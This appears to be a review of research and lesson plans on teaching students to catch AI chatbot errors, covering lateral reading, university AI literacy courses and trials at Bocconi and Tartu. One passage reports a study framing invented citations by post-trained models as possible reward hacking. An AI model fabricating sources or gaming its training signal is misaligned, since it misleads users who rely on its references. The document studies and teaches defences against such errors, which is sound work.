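Showing students a mix of right and wrong answers would help with both problems. In a lesson plan from the City University of New York (CUNY), the teacher prepares two or three AI answers in advance, with a hallucination in at least one. If the others are correct and the teacher doesn't say which is which, students have to look for reasons to accept an answer as well as reasons to reject it.

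### Do the examples still match the tools?

Sivenas had tested the questions for the Greek lesson beforehand, so ChatGPT-5's mistakes didn't happen by chance. As models improve, teachers will have to look harder for such questions, and some that used to work no longer do. Physics teachers could once rely on questions about graphs, for example, but O'Brien and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 typically got 11 out of 26 right and GPT-5 got 24. The five plain factual errors found in 3,617 LearnLM tutoring messages suggest that such errors have become rare in some kinds of schoolwork too. The questions about recent events that caught out Li's students would probably work now only on a chatbot with web search switched off.

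Invented references have become less common but haven't gone away. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a 2023 study found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were entirely invented. Rao and colleagues report that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses cited by systems with search were invented. The two measures are too different to give a rate of improvement, and the systems Rao and colleagues tested were from 2025 or earlier.

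Their results give teachers some idea of where to look for bad links. The "deep research" modes that write long reports invented 10.7 percent of their web addresses, against 4.8 percent for ordinary chatbots with search, so a longer list of sources isn't a sign of a better one. Results also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4 percent of links in mathematics didn't work, compared with 17 percent in healthcare and medicine, though those figures include real pages that have since disappeared. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of broken links fell below 1 percent. If companies build such tools into their chatbots, dead links may soon be an outdated example too, although a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

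Chatbots still get small details of real references wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises research in which titles were the most accurate part of a reference and DOIs, the codes that identify a paper online, were the least accurate. Volume and page numbers were also often wrong. The invented co-authors that Topaz and colleagues found are a similar kind of error. A reference to a real paper that lists two wrong authors would make a much better classroom example than a misspelled map, because a search for the title won't reveal the error.

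Asking a chatbot for its sources can lead it to invent more citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open models, which anyone can download, and varied whether the prompt asked for citations. The request sharply increased the number of invented citations in models that had been through post-training, but had no such general effect on models that had only been through pre-training. A third of the questions had no correct citation to find, and the models were smaller than the leading chatbots, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary homework. The increase still matters for lessons, because asking for sources sounds like a way of checking an answer but works as one only if the student opens the sources and reads them.

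An outdated example can do more harm than no example. If a teacher promises a mistake and the chatbot gets the answer right, students may reasonably conclude that the problem has been fixed and they no longer need to check. A saved screenshot avoids a failed live demonstration, but students can still try the same question on their phones. An AI tool still drew the world map incorrectly in July 2026, but Gecker and Bynum don't name the tool, and another one might have drawn it correctly.

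One way round this is to plant the errors. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, ran workshops in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. When a child's instructions were vague or inconsistent, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies so that they stayed fluent but became wrong. This method can keep producing convincing errors however the underlying model changes. But the rewriting stopped once the instructions were good enough, so children could easily conclude, wrongly, that a well-instructed chatbot doesn't make mistakes. Planting errors at random would avoid that, as long as the teacher explains afterwards what happened.

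O'Brien and colleagues found an exercise that works even when the chatbot is right. Their students used an LLM to learn how to solve a problem about how a sound's pitch changes when a listener moves towards it (the Doppler effect). Nearly all of them got the right answer, and most rated their understanding at 7 out of 10 or higher. They then tried a second problem without the LLM, in which the source of the sound was moving. Most got it wrong, and many of those seemed confident in their answer. Better models won't make this exercise obsolete, because students make the mistake themselves. But it teaches them to doubt their understanding after a chatbot's help, and they would still need separate practice at catching a chatbot's wrong answers.

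## Lateral reading: a tested way to teach checking

Lateral reading, which means looking a source up elsewhere, is the best-tested way to give students practice at checking. Researchers developed it for websites about five years before ChatGPT came out, and some of the ready-made lessons on AI errors use it.

### How fact checkers read

The idea comes from *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), a study in which ten professional fact checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, they compared articles about bullying from two American organisations of children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred and broke away from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants judged an article on minimumwage.com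 that argued against higher wages. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a research organisation but was created by a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site (out of 2) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for judging the Academy's site (out of 2) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
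| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 100% | 60% | 40% |

One fact checker dealt with minimumwage.com like this:

1. She glanced at the article for six seconds, clicked on "About" and learned that the institute ran the site.
2. She opened the institute's own site in a new tab and found its description of itself "profoundly not helpful".
3. She searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch, which described the institute as a PR firm's front group.
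4. She followed a citation in that entry to a radio story and searched the text for the institute's name, to confirm what SourceWatch said.
5. She went back to the article, a little over two minutes after she started.

She had barely read the article, whereas most of the historians and students read the page and looked there for reasons to trust it. Seven historians commented on the references at the bottom of the College's article. Students liked its layout and lack of advertisements, and 60 percent of them judged the College more reliable than the Academy. A chatbot can produce a tidy layout and references for any answer, so these habits would work even worse for students checking its answers.

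Leaving the page doesn't help much if the search is poor. One historian opened a new tab but searched for little more than the site's name, and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. Adding a word such as "funding" might have helped. Readers also need click restraint, which *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes as looking carefully through the search results before choosing one.

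The fact checkers got full marks for the reliable site as well as the unreliable one, so they weren't simply suspicious of everything.

### The trial in Lincoln, Nebraska

Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested whether ordinary teachers could pass these habits on. They compared 271 students who had the new lessons with 228 in regular classes, all taking a government course that the district requires. According to Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, the study covered all six of the district's high schools in spring 2019, and the new material took six 50-minute lessons. The teachers had training first. An earlier pilot with 441 students elsewhere had persuaded the researchers to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading.

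One lesson shows students that a source can be more or less trustworthy than it looks. The teacher judges the website of the Against Malaria Foundation by its appearance, which seems doubtful because the site has a .com address, a plain design and red buttons asking for money. Groups of students then search for the organisation and find that it is a respected charity. They do the same with a tweet by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, and find that he sells supplements and that American regulators have repeatedly warned him about illegal claims.

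The students took a test at the start and end of the semester, with new material the second time. Wineburg and colleagues asked them, for example, to judge a climate change website funded by fossil fuel companies, and an unknown user's photo that supposedly showed flowers damaged by the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Doubt was the right response to both, so a student who had only become more suspicious could have gained some points. Suspicion was less useful in other tasks, where students had to choose the better of two sources, such as a well-referenced Wikipedia entry and a gun lobby's text on a university web address.

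In an early analysis of about 460 students, those taught lateral reading improved by about 2.5 points on a 14-point scale, compared with just over half a point in the regular classes (Sawchuk, 2020, *A 'Good News' Story*). Andrews describes the taught students' scores as having doubled, to half of the possible points. The final level may have been lower, since *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI* (Breakstone, 2025) gives the taught classes' average after the lessons as 5.1, which would be little more than a third of the points if the scale is the same. Either way, the lessons had a clear effect, but the students still missed half or more of the points.

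There are some reasons for caution. The researchers randomly assigned whole schools, and with only six, chance differences between them could have affected the results. The team was also testing its own curriculum, with money from Google's charitable arm. Sawchuk mentions preliminary evidence that Black students and students who don't speak English at home improved less than their classmates.

### Do the gains last?

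A larger Canadian study followed some students for longer. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues tested 2,278 middle and high school students who took a course called CTRL-F. Before the course, students said they preferred some lateral reading strategies but rarely used them. Afterwards, they used them more than a comparison group did, and their stated preferences matched their behavior more closely. This is one of the clearest signs that lessons can narrow that gap, at least in a test.

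*The Evidence*, published by CIVIX, which runs the course, reports that students read laterally 11 percent of the time before the course and 59 percent a week after it. The rate had not fallen six weeks after the course. That is encouraging, but only 994 students took the later test, and they may have been in the keener classes. The test also asked students to evaluate sources, so it doesn't show that they did so on their own at home.

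Other trials also found benefits, though their results vary a great deal. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of lessons on judging sources. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, which would put the average taught student ahead of about two thirds of untaught ones. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches they compared, and lessons that used the open internet worked better. But they estimate that a new study of such a lesson could find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one, so a school can't assume that its own version will work as well as the one in Nebraska.

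### What changes with a chatbot

Lateral reading saves time on the web because one check of a source covers a lot of text. Once the fact checkers knew who ran minimumwage.com, they had good reason to doubt everything on it. But a student learns almost nothing about whether a particular chatbot answer is right by looking up the company behind the chatbot, since the same chatbot produces right and wrong statements, often in one paragraph. The student has to check each claim separately.

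When a chatbot's answer blends many sources or names none, Mary McVee, a professor of literacy education, suggests in *What students should check before trusting an AI answer* (2026) that students ask the chatbot for its sources and then find the originals. Looking for the originals is essential because the chatbot may have invented the sources. If the answer includes links, she advises opening them to see whether they support it.

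Checking a chatbot's answer involves opening its links and also seeing whether independent sources agree. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults use Google and Bing Chat, an early chatbot with web search, for questions about science. With the chatbot, participants often checked whether it had summarised its sources correctly, but not whether independent sources agreed. Many also judged the cited sources by whether they recognised the names, without examining them. Someone who checks this way will catch an inaccurate summary but miss errors in the pages themselves, which the chatbot selected.

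When students search the web to check a chatbot's answer, the first thing on the results page may be another AI answer. If Google's AI summary repeats the chatbot's statement, that is weak confirmation, because both may draw on the same page or make the same mistake. Ordinary search results aren't always better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that search results failed to challenge false narratives more often than chatbots did, even though a search counted as a failure only if all the relevant links on the first page were misleading. Propaganda is an unusual topic, so the result may not hold for homework, but it suggests that leaving the chatbot helps only if the student finds a better source.

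### Checking one answer

In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution, and the chatbot got two details wrong. The example below uses those two errors, but the rest of the answer and the page it cites are invented.

A student asks a chatbot what happened at Lexington, and it replies: "The battle took place on 19 April 1775. An unknown British soldier fired the first shot. Eight colonists died, along with two or three British soldiers." The chatbot links to a travel blog.

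The student splits the answer into four claims, because some could be right and others wrong. She opens the blog and looks for each claim. Then she looks for the same facts in a source that the chatbot didn't choose. Wineburg and Ziv recommend Wikipedia for this, because its rules require claims to be supported by sources that readers can look up.

| Claim | Travel blog | Independent source | Decision |
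|---|---|---|---|
| The date was 19 April 1775 | Agrees | Agrees | Accept |
| An unknown British soldier fired first | Mentions a shot but not who fired it | Nobody knows who fired first | Revise to "nobody knows who fired first" |
| Eight colonists died | Agrees | Agrees | Accept |
| Two or three British soldiers died | Agrees | None died | Reject |

The blog and the independent source, an encyclopedia, disagree about the number of British deaths, so the student uses lateral reading in its original form to check both. She searches for the blog's author, who writes mainly about hotels, and follows the encyclopedia's footnote to a historian's book. If she still can't decide, she can leave the number out.

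If she had opened only the blog, she would have caught the mistake about the first shot but missed the one about the deaths. Throwing out the whole answer after finding one error would have meant losing two correct facts. Wineburg and Ziv quote one professor who advises students to wait for something that "sounds fishy". That wouldn't have helped her either, because both errors sound reasonable to students who are still learning the history.

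Checking three short sentences this way takes several minutes, so a student can't do it for every answer. In an essay about who started the war, the claim about the first shot is the one to check first, because the argument depends on it.

### Lessons for AI answers, and the missing trial

The Digital Inquiry Group, which grew out of the Stanford team behind the Nebraska lessons, now has a lesson called *AI Chatbot Claims*. Students learn how a chatbot produces information and then use lateral reading to investigate some of its claims. iCivics, the civics education organisation that helped to make the lesson, lists it on its own site as *Artificially Speaking*, for grades 6 to 12.

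William & Mary's worksheet *Lateral Reading with AI* (2026) addresses AI summaries in search results. Students google a question about something they are studying and copy part of the AI summary. They open two of the sources it cites, find the passages it probably used and copy them next to the summary text. Then they choose a search result that the summary didn't cite. Dabran-Zivan's participants tended to skip this last step, and including it on a worksheet is an easy way to teach it.

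None of these lessons comes with results, and there seems to be no published trial from 2025 or 2026 of lateral reading lessons adapted to chatbot answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, the French school experiment, tested a broader AI literacy workshop. The Digital Inquiry Group has continued to test its lessons on websites and social media. Wineburg reports in the group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation* that scores rose by 18 percent among 3,488 Georgia State University students after 150 minutes of online modules, but that test, too, was about misleading websites and posts.

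The closest study to a trial with chatbots compared tools, not lessons. In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) randomly assigned 96 vocational students to use a chatbot, ordinary web search or both, and told them all to verify their information. Students with only the chatbot finished fastest, had the most trust in what they found and cross-checked least. Those with both tools cross-checked most and did best on a similar task straight afterwards, with the same tools. So a lesson on checking chatbots should at least give students a search engine. But as Ma and colleagues point out, the study doesn't show that students would use it to check without being told to.

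The success of these lessons with websites therefore doesn't yet show that they work for chatbots. Students in Nebraska and Canada learned to ask who was behind a page, but they may not think to split a chatbot's answer into claims when it has no obvious author to look up. A trial could settle this fairly cheaply by adding right and wrong chatbot claims to the existing tests, including some wrong claims that the cited page supports.

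## University courses that teach students to judge AI output

A university course can spend a whole semester on AI errors and give marks for checking, which few school lessons do. Two 2026 papers describe courses that teach students to judge AI output. At George Mason University in Virginia, students run experiments to find out whether chatbots reason properly. At Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, students write a literature review with AI tools and document their checks. Neither paper measured whether the course helped students catch more errors.

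### An exam about chatbot reasoning

*From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026) describes UNIV 182, the George Mason course. It has no entry requirements, and more than 80 percent of its students come from outside science and technology subjects. Students build simple image classifiers, learn how language models work, debate the use of AI, and finish by designing an AI product and defending it in front of outside professionals.

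The midterm exam deals most directly with wrong answers. Teams choose a kind of reasoning, such as mathematical or causal, write their own test questions and put them to several chatbots under controlled conditions. They mark each reply on whether the answer is right and, separately, on whether the explanation holds up. In an invented example, a chatbot says 91 isn't a prime number because it ends in 1. The answer is right (91 is 7 × 13), but the explanation is wrong, since 31 also ends in 1 and is prime. The teams found right answers with faulty reasoning and wrong answers with plausible explanations. They sometimes disagreed among themselves about the marks.

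This exercise is better practice than looking for glaring mistakes, because students also have to give credit for what the chatbot gets right. It also catches faulty reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. The answer about 91 is right, but a student who learns the rule behind it will get 31 wrong. The exercise would probably work without the rest of the course, since students don't need to understand neural networks to mark an explanation.

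The course first ran in autumn 2025, and 33 of the 38 students passed. Shehu classified the reasoning in their work at four points in the semester. In the third homework, after the midterm, students made something with AI, such as a poem, an image or a game, and evaluated it. In 70 percent of submissions, they distinguished how polished the output seemed from whether it was accurate, original or otherwise sound. In 55 percent, they tested the AI systematically, for example by varying the prompt, although the assignment hadn't told them to.

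That unprompted testing is the most encouraging result, but it came in an assignment entirely about evaluating AI output. Shehu reports that these habits were essentially absent from the first homework, but there students wrote about the use of AI in an industry of their choice. They had no particular output to test, so the comparison can't show how much they improved. A poem also has few facts to get wrong, and a student who called it unoriginal could count as having looked beyond the polished writing. Shehu designed the course, taught it and classified the students' work.

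On the end-of-course questionnaire, students rated their understanding of the main concepts at 4.42 out of 5 on average. The study had no comparison group. Shehu acknowledges that the students who finished may have been unusually motivated, and leaves open whether the skills last beyond the semester.

### Marks for checking

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh, which ran in spring 2026 and was open to undergraduates and graduate students in any subject. In the first session, students learned that chatbots generate plausible text and that an invented citation looks just like a real one. Much later, they studied five kinds of hallucination: false citations, false statistics, false accounts of methods, false accounts of theories, and false summaries of a field. The last kind includes claims that researchers agree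 when they don't, or that nobody has studied a question when somebody has.

Gogovi delayed the full list until students had used AI on their own topics for several weeks and run into such errors themselves. Gogovi believed this made them take the material more seriously, because it explained things that had already puzzled them. That is plausible, but the course had run only once, so Gogovi could not compare it with a class taught in the other order.

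The course also teaches students how much to check, which most of the school lessons leave out. Students learn to check every reference that a general chatbot generates without searching, but Gogovi considers checking a quarter of the items enough for most purposes when a research tool such as Elicit extracts information from a paper it has retrieved. The distinction is sound, but Gogovi's error rate for chatbot citations, 30 to 50 percent, needs updating because it comes from 2023 articles and the leading chatbots can now search the web.

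Checking a quarter of the items is also too little when every item matters. If 4 items in 100 are wrong, a random sample of 25 will miss all four about 31 percent of the time. Spot checks give a rough idea of how reliable a batch is, but they leave most of its errors uncorrected.

Students are graded on all this, with weekly assignments counting for 60 percent of the grade and the final literature review for 25 percent. With each assignment, students submit a record of the tool they used, what they used it for, the exact prompt, the output, how they checked it, the error rate they found and how they corrected the errors. Two of the four marking criteria are whether students independently confirmed facts, citations and statistics, and whether they can explain and defend everything they hand in. A student who checks ten claims and finds nothing wrong can still complete the record, whereas students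 in the model lesson from the European Commission and OECD are asked to identify an error.

When students use AI to sort papers into categories, they have to test the categories too. They take a quarter of the papers, have them classified independently, and calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two sets of classifications agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

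If two people put 85 percent of the papers in the same category, and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. A high kappa means people can use the categories consistently. It doesn't prove the categories are right, since two readers can make the same mistake.

The outcome measures were much less demanding than the coursework. Students rated their own confidence or ability from 1 to 5 in the first and last weeks.

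| | Week 1 | Week 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI hallucinations | 2.88 | 4.08 |
| Verifying AI output | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| Crediting AI's contribution correctly | 2.12 | 4.12 |
| Reading complex research papers | 3.68 | 4.08 |

The first three gains are large and statistically significant among the 26 students who answered both times, but the gain in reading papers isn't. A student who becomes more confident at spotting hallucinations without getting better at it is worse off, because she may check less. Gogovi agrees that confidence is only a proxy for skill. The study also had no comparison group.

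The students' records are more informative than the ratings, but they are hard to interpret. Students reported fewer errors as their prompts improved over the semester. Gogovi suggests that better prompts produce output that is easier to check. Students may also have looked less carefully over time, and several complained that the assignments took too long.

Students had to write the methods section of their final review without AI, and some of these sections were vague or wrong about the checks the students had made, even though they had spent a semester documenting their checks for marks. This is a reason to doubt students' own accounts of their checking. A one-off questionnaire asking whether they usually check is unlikely to be more accurate.

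### Campus requirements and company courses

Courses like these reach about 30 or 40 students at a time, but Purdue University in Indiana is taking a broader approach. In December 2025, its trustees approved an "AI working competency" as a graduation requirement for undergraduates entering from autumn 2026. Students should know the main strengths and limits of AI tools in their own field and be able to defend decisions that draw on AI. The university is leaving the detailed standards to individual subjects, which makes sense because a nurse and an engineer need to watch for different errors. But one department could then require students to check AI output while another accepts an essay about AI's limits.

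AI companies offer online courses that are open to anyone. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a free one called *AI Fluency*, developed with two academics. It teaches four skills: delegation (deciding what to give to AI), description (explaining what you want), discernment (judging what comes back) and diligence (taking responsibility for the result). Discernment includes judging the accuracy of the output and looking for faults in the reasoning that led to it, though looking for faults, while useful, doesn't replace verification.

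A company that sells a chatbot has good reason to teach people to use it well but less reason to teach them when not to use it, though lessons on delegation do cover that choice. The greater weakness of online courses is that nobody watches the students work. Shehu says OpenAI Academy and Google AI Essentials can explain AI to very large numbers of people but can't offer the marked assignments and supervised practice of a semester course.

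### Learning by being fooled

Some teachers think that explanations of AI errors will never be enough, and that students have to be fooled first. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, bases this argument on a theory by the psychologist William McGuire. In 1961 McGuire proposed that people resist persuasion better if they have already answered weak versions of the opposing arguments, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Researchers have since applied the idea to misinformation. In one experiment, they showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, and viewers then recognised the techniques better.

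Komissarov expects students to go through three phases. At first AI impresses them and they accept what it produces. Then it fails them in a way that matters, and they feel frustrated or embarrassed. Finally they learn to judge each task separately. According to Komissarov, telling students about hallucinations can't replace the second phase.

The teaching built on this idea trains students in calibrated trust. They start with creative tasks, where errors do little harm, and move on to factual and then personal ones. They label tasks by risk with traffic-light colours, so a birthday poem is green and a clause in a legal contract is red. They also decide whether to accept an answer, verify it or take it to a human expert.

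Komissarov's evidence comes mainly from an online programming course with 57 students in autumn 2025, and includes two cases. One student let AI design an entire application, which ran during a live demonstration but gave wrong results. The student called this "humiliating". After that, the student designed the overall structure alone, used AI only for individual functions, and wrote tests to check whether the parts worked together. Another student asked AI for feedback on a statistical method and got lavish praise, but a classmate immediately found a basic error in the work. From then on, the student always asked the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

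The first student learned to verify. The second learned to ask a chatbot for faults, which is less useful because the chatbot may invent one or miss the real one again. A classmate, not the chatbot, caught the error. Both failures arose in the students' own projects, so there was no guarantee that every student would experience one, or that a failure in front of classmates would be mild.

Komissarov calls the evidence "informal teaching observations, not controlled measurements". There was no comparison group and no validated measure of trust before and after. Komissarov also knew the theory and may have been more likely to notice cases that fitted it.

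The trial that Komissarov says is needed would have these features:

- Researchers randomly assign students to inoculation lessons, to lessons that only tell them about AI errors, or to no lessons.
- They use validated measures of how well students calibrate their trust.
- Some time later, they observe the decisions students actually make when using AI.
- They test whether practice with one kind of AI distortion also protects against others.

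The group that is only told about errors matters most, because it is needed to show whether being fooled adds anything to an ordinary explanation. The delay matters too, since Komissarov cites research in which inoculation against misinformation weakened after about 13 days without a reminder. The test would need to include many correct AI answers, because an embarrassed student may stop trusting AI even when it is right.

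Li and colleagues' students improved much less with links than with facts, and such a trial might find something similar. If that pattern holds, students may have to be fooled separately by each kind of error, which would take a lot of class time.

### The Bocconi trial

In November 2025, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 1,053 first-year students in 13 classes of a management course at Bocconi University in Milan (*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, 2026). They randomly assigned each class to receive access to ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both, or neither.

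The training was a short game about policies in an imaginary city. Students answered 12 questions and got feedback that taught them to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link works, and say when it would fail. The other classes answered the same questions without the teaching. All the students then wrote a recommendation of about 180 words on how the university shop could get more former students to notice and buy its products. Three trained master's students rated each recommendation from 1 to 5, without knowing which group it came from.

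| Average rating (number of students) | No training | Causal reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| **No ChatGPT** | 2.2 (249) | 2.1 (256) |
| **ChatGPT** | 3.1 (197) | 3.0 (351) |

ChatGPT raised the ratings by almost a point, but the training didn't raise them. The study randomised only 13 classes, so differences between classes may have affected the exact figures, but the effect of ChatGPT is too large to dismiss. The recommendations written with ChatGPT had more ideas and clearer logic, and were closer to those of three experts.

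The training did lead students to explain more often why an idea should work and when it might not, and their ideas differed more from one another's. The raters tended to give lower marks to recommendations with these features, because the marking scheme rewarded conventional marketing advice.

Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that students keep using a thinking skill even when they have a capable AI tool. The trial offers only limited support for this, because students had finished the training minutes before the task, and the trained groups saw a reminder just beforehand to use the skills from the game. It matters more to teachers whether students would use those skills a month later without the reminder.

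OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was closely involved in the study. Two of the researchers work there, a third contributed while employed there and a fourth was a paid contractor. OpenAI's own summary, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), describes the study as a collaboration with its economic research team. The company's involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and one result is less favorable to its product, since ChatGPT on its own did little to increase the variety of ideas.

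The trial did not measure whether students can detect AI errors. Advice about a university shop has no single right answer, and the researchers planted no mistakes in ChatGPT's replies. The training was about reasoning in general and didn't mention AI errors. The closest measure was a questionnaire item, "If AI suggests a solution, I tend to accept it automatically". Students answered it before and after the task, but the paper reports only the earlier answers, which averaged 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. OpenAI says students with ChatGPT still had to "evaluate the responses", but a student could have pasted in the first reply and received a good rating. Asirvatham and colleagues say they can't tell whether students learned anything from ChatGPT or only obtained better text from it.

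### What grades and self-ratings can support

The Bocconi results show that grades can be a misleading measure of an AI course. The training changed students' reasoning but didn't improve their marks. Marks did improve when students had access to ChatGPT, though there was no evidence that they had learned to judge its output. Students at George Mason and Lehigh also used AI in some of their graded work, so a strong final project may be partly due to the course and partly due to the tool, and its grade doesn't show how much each contributed.

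Grades are better evidence when they reward the checking itself, as at Lehigh. A good grade there shows that a student can check citations and document the result when a teacher requires it, which many students elsewhere may never have done. But the grade is also the reason to check, and that reason disappears when the course ends. In the final survey, 88 percent of the Lehigh students said they were likely to use the skills in future research. That figure measures only what they intended to do, and the students had just complained about the workload.

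Instructors can use self-ratings to learn whether assignments are too long or students feel unprepared to credit AI properly, but self-ratings can't establish that students detect more errors.

Lehigh could learn more from work its students already hand in. An independent checker could count how many references were wrong in a random sample of those that students marked as verified. The checker could also count how many of the AI claims that students rejected were right. Together the two figures would show whether students were catching errors or just cutting whatever looked doubtful. Lehigh would still need a comparison group to measure what the course added, and a later test with no marks for checking to see whether students kept checking afterwards.

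## The Estonian experiment: a short text about ChatGPT's limits

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025), of the University of Tartu in Estonia, tested whether reading a page about AI errors changes what students do with ChatGPT's advice. They ran the experiment online in October 2024, shortly before Estonia announced AI Leap, its programme for bringing chatbots into secondary schools. They randomly assigned students to groups, gave them a mix of right and wrong advice, and counted how often students accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. Students thought the study was about their motivation and were not warned that it tested their judgement.

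Students who read about ChatGPT's limits rejected more of its right answers and didn't clearly accept fewer of its wrong ones. But only 36 students took part, so the findings are quite uncertain, especially about the wrong answers.

### Two texts and eight puzzles

Puppart and Aru invited 72 schools, and ten agreed to pass the invitation on to their final-year students. After exclusions, the analysis included 36 students. Of these, 17 had read a short introduction describing what ChatGPT is good at, such as translating and summarising. The other 19 had read the same introduction plus a longer part on how ChatGPT works, how to write prompts and what it gets wrong. Students given the longer text spent 4.3 minutes reading on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for those given the short one.

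The long text illustrates next-word prediction with the sentence "The dog is...". It warns about invented facts, biased output and mistakes in maths and logic, and shows examples in screenshots. In one, ChatGPT described Jaan Tõnisson, an Estonian statesman, as a wrestler. Readers also learn that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong and that its mistakes are unpredictable. The text ends by advising them to ask the same question several times in different words, ask for the reasoning, and verify facts in other sources.

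All the students then worked on eight puzzles from the Kangaroo maths competition, at a level meant for grades 7 and 8. Each puzzle had a screenshot below it of a solution by GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Puppart and Aru had picked four puzzles that GPT-4o solved and four for which its wrong solution looked trustworthy at first. Students had no time limit. For each puzzle, they were asked "Do you use ChatGPT's recommendation?" If they said yes, ChatGPT's answer became theirs; otherwise, they chose from four other answers.

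### A puzzle about four ages

In one of the puzzles, Emma, Ivi, Rita and Siiri are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, in some order. Siiri's age plus Emma's is divisible by five, and so is Siiri's age plus Rita's. The question is how old Siiri and Ivi are together.

Only two pairs of these ages add up to a multiple of five: 3 + 12 = 15 and 8 + 12 = 20. Since 12 is in both pairs, Siiri is 12. Emma and Rita are 3 and 8, which leaves 14 for Ivi, so the answer is 26.

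ChatGPT's solution ruled out 12 as Siiri's age and gave 14 instead. It gave two of the other girls the ages 12 and 6, although none of the four is 6, and then changed the 6 to an 8 without explanation. The two sums are then 26 and 22, neither of which is divisible by five. A student who put the ages back into the puzzle would have noticed the error in seconds. Yet 21 of the 36 students accepted this advice, more than accepted any other wrong solution. Ten of the 15 who rejected it chose the right answer.

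A puzzle about clocks shows that students could also reject bad advice without knowing what was wrong with it. Tiit thinks his clock is 5 minutes fast, but it is 10 minutes slow. Leo thinks his is 10 minutes slow, but it is 5 minutes fast. When Tiit believes it is 12:00, his clock must show 12:05, so the real time is 12:15. Leo's clock then shows 12:20, and Leo believes it is 12:30. ChatGPT's solution went wrong at the start by having Tiit's clock show 11:55.

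Half the students rejected this advice, but only one of those 18 then chose 12:30. Some may have spotted ChatGPT's mistake but made a different one, and others may simply have distrusted ChatGPT. Across the four puzzles with wrong advice, students who rejected it chose the right answer 22 times out of 69. Guessing among the four options would have produced about 17 right answers.

### What the long text changed

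| | Long text, with ChatGPT's limits | Short text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right advice rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in rejecting right advice is statistically significant (p = 0.025) and fairly large (0.78 standard deviations), but the difference in accepting wrong advice isn't significant.

Students rated themselves better informed about using ChatGPT wisely after the long text (3.42 on a scale from 1 to 4) than after the short one (2.77), although their decisions after the long text were, if anything, worse. They felt about equally well informed about ChatGPT's limitations (2.95 and 2.77), even though the long text covers these at length. Puppart and Aru suggest that students may have known about the limitations already, which would fit Li's American students, all of whom knew before their lesson that chatbots can produce false information.

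The long text didn't make students take longer over their decisions either. Both groups spent a little over a minute and a half on each one. Students who took longer over wrong advice accepted less of it, and Puppart and Aru link this to research that attributes over-reliance to fast thinking. But students who took longer over correct advice also rejected more of it, so telling students to slow down might not improve their judgement.

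Puppart and Aru chose the eight puzzles so that ChatGPT answered half of them wrong. A student who accepted every ChatGPT answer would have got four right, slightly more than the students' average of about three and a half.

### If fewer of the answers were wrong

Puppart and Aru don't combine the two error rates, but their figures show how well each group told right advice from wrong. Students who read the short text accepted 80.9 percent of right advice and 55.9 percent of wrong advice, a gap of 25 points. Those who read the long text accepted 63.2 and 48.7 percent, a gap of 14.5 points. Someone who couldn't tell the difference would have a gap of zero. In groups this small, the drop could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the long text helped students tell right advice from wrong.

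Few students use a chatbot that is wrong half the time, so the next table varies the share of wrong advice and keeps the acceptance rates the same. A decision counts as right if the student accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Right decisions, long text | Right decisions, short text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 57% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 62% | 77% |

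If 10 percent of ChatGPT's advice is wrong, students who read the short text would correctly accept or reject it about 77 percent of the time (0.9 × 80.9 + 0.1 × 44.1). For the long text, the figure is about 62 percent (0.9 × 63.2 + 0.1 × 51.3). At these acceptance rates, the long text would lead to better decisions than the short one only if ChatGPT were wrong more than about 71 percent of the time.

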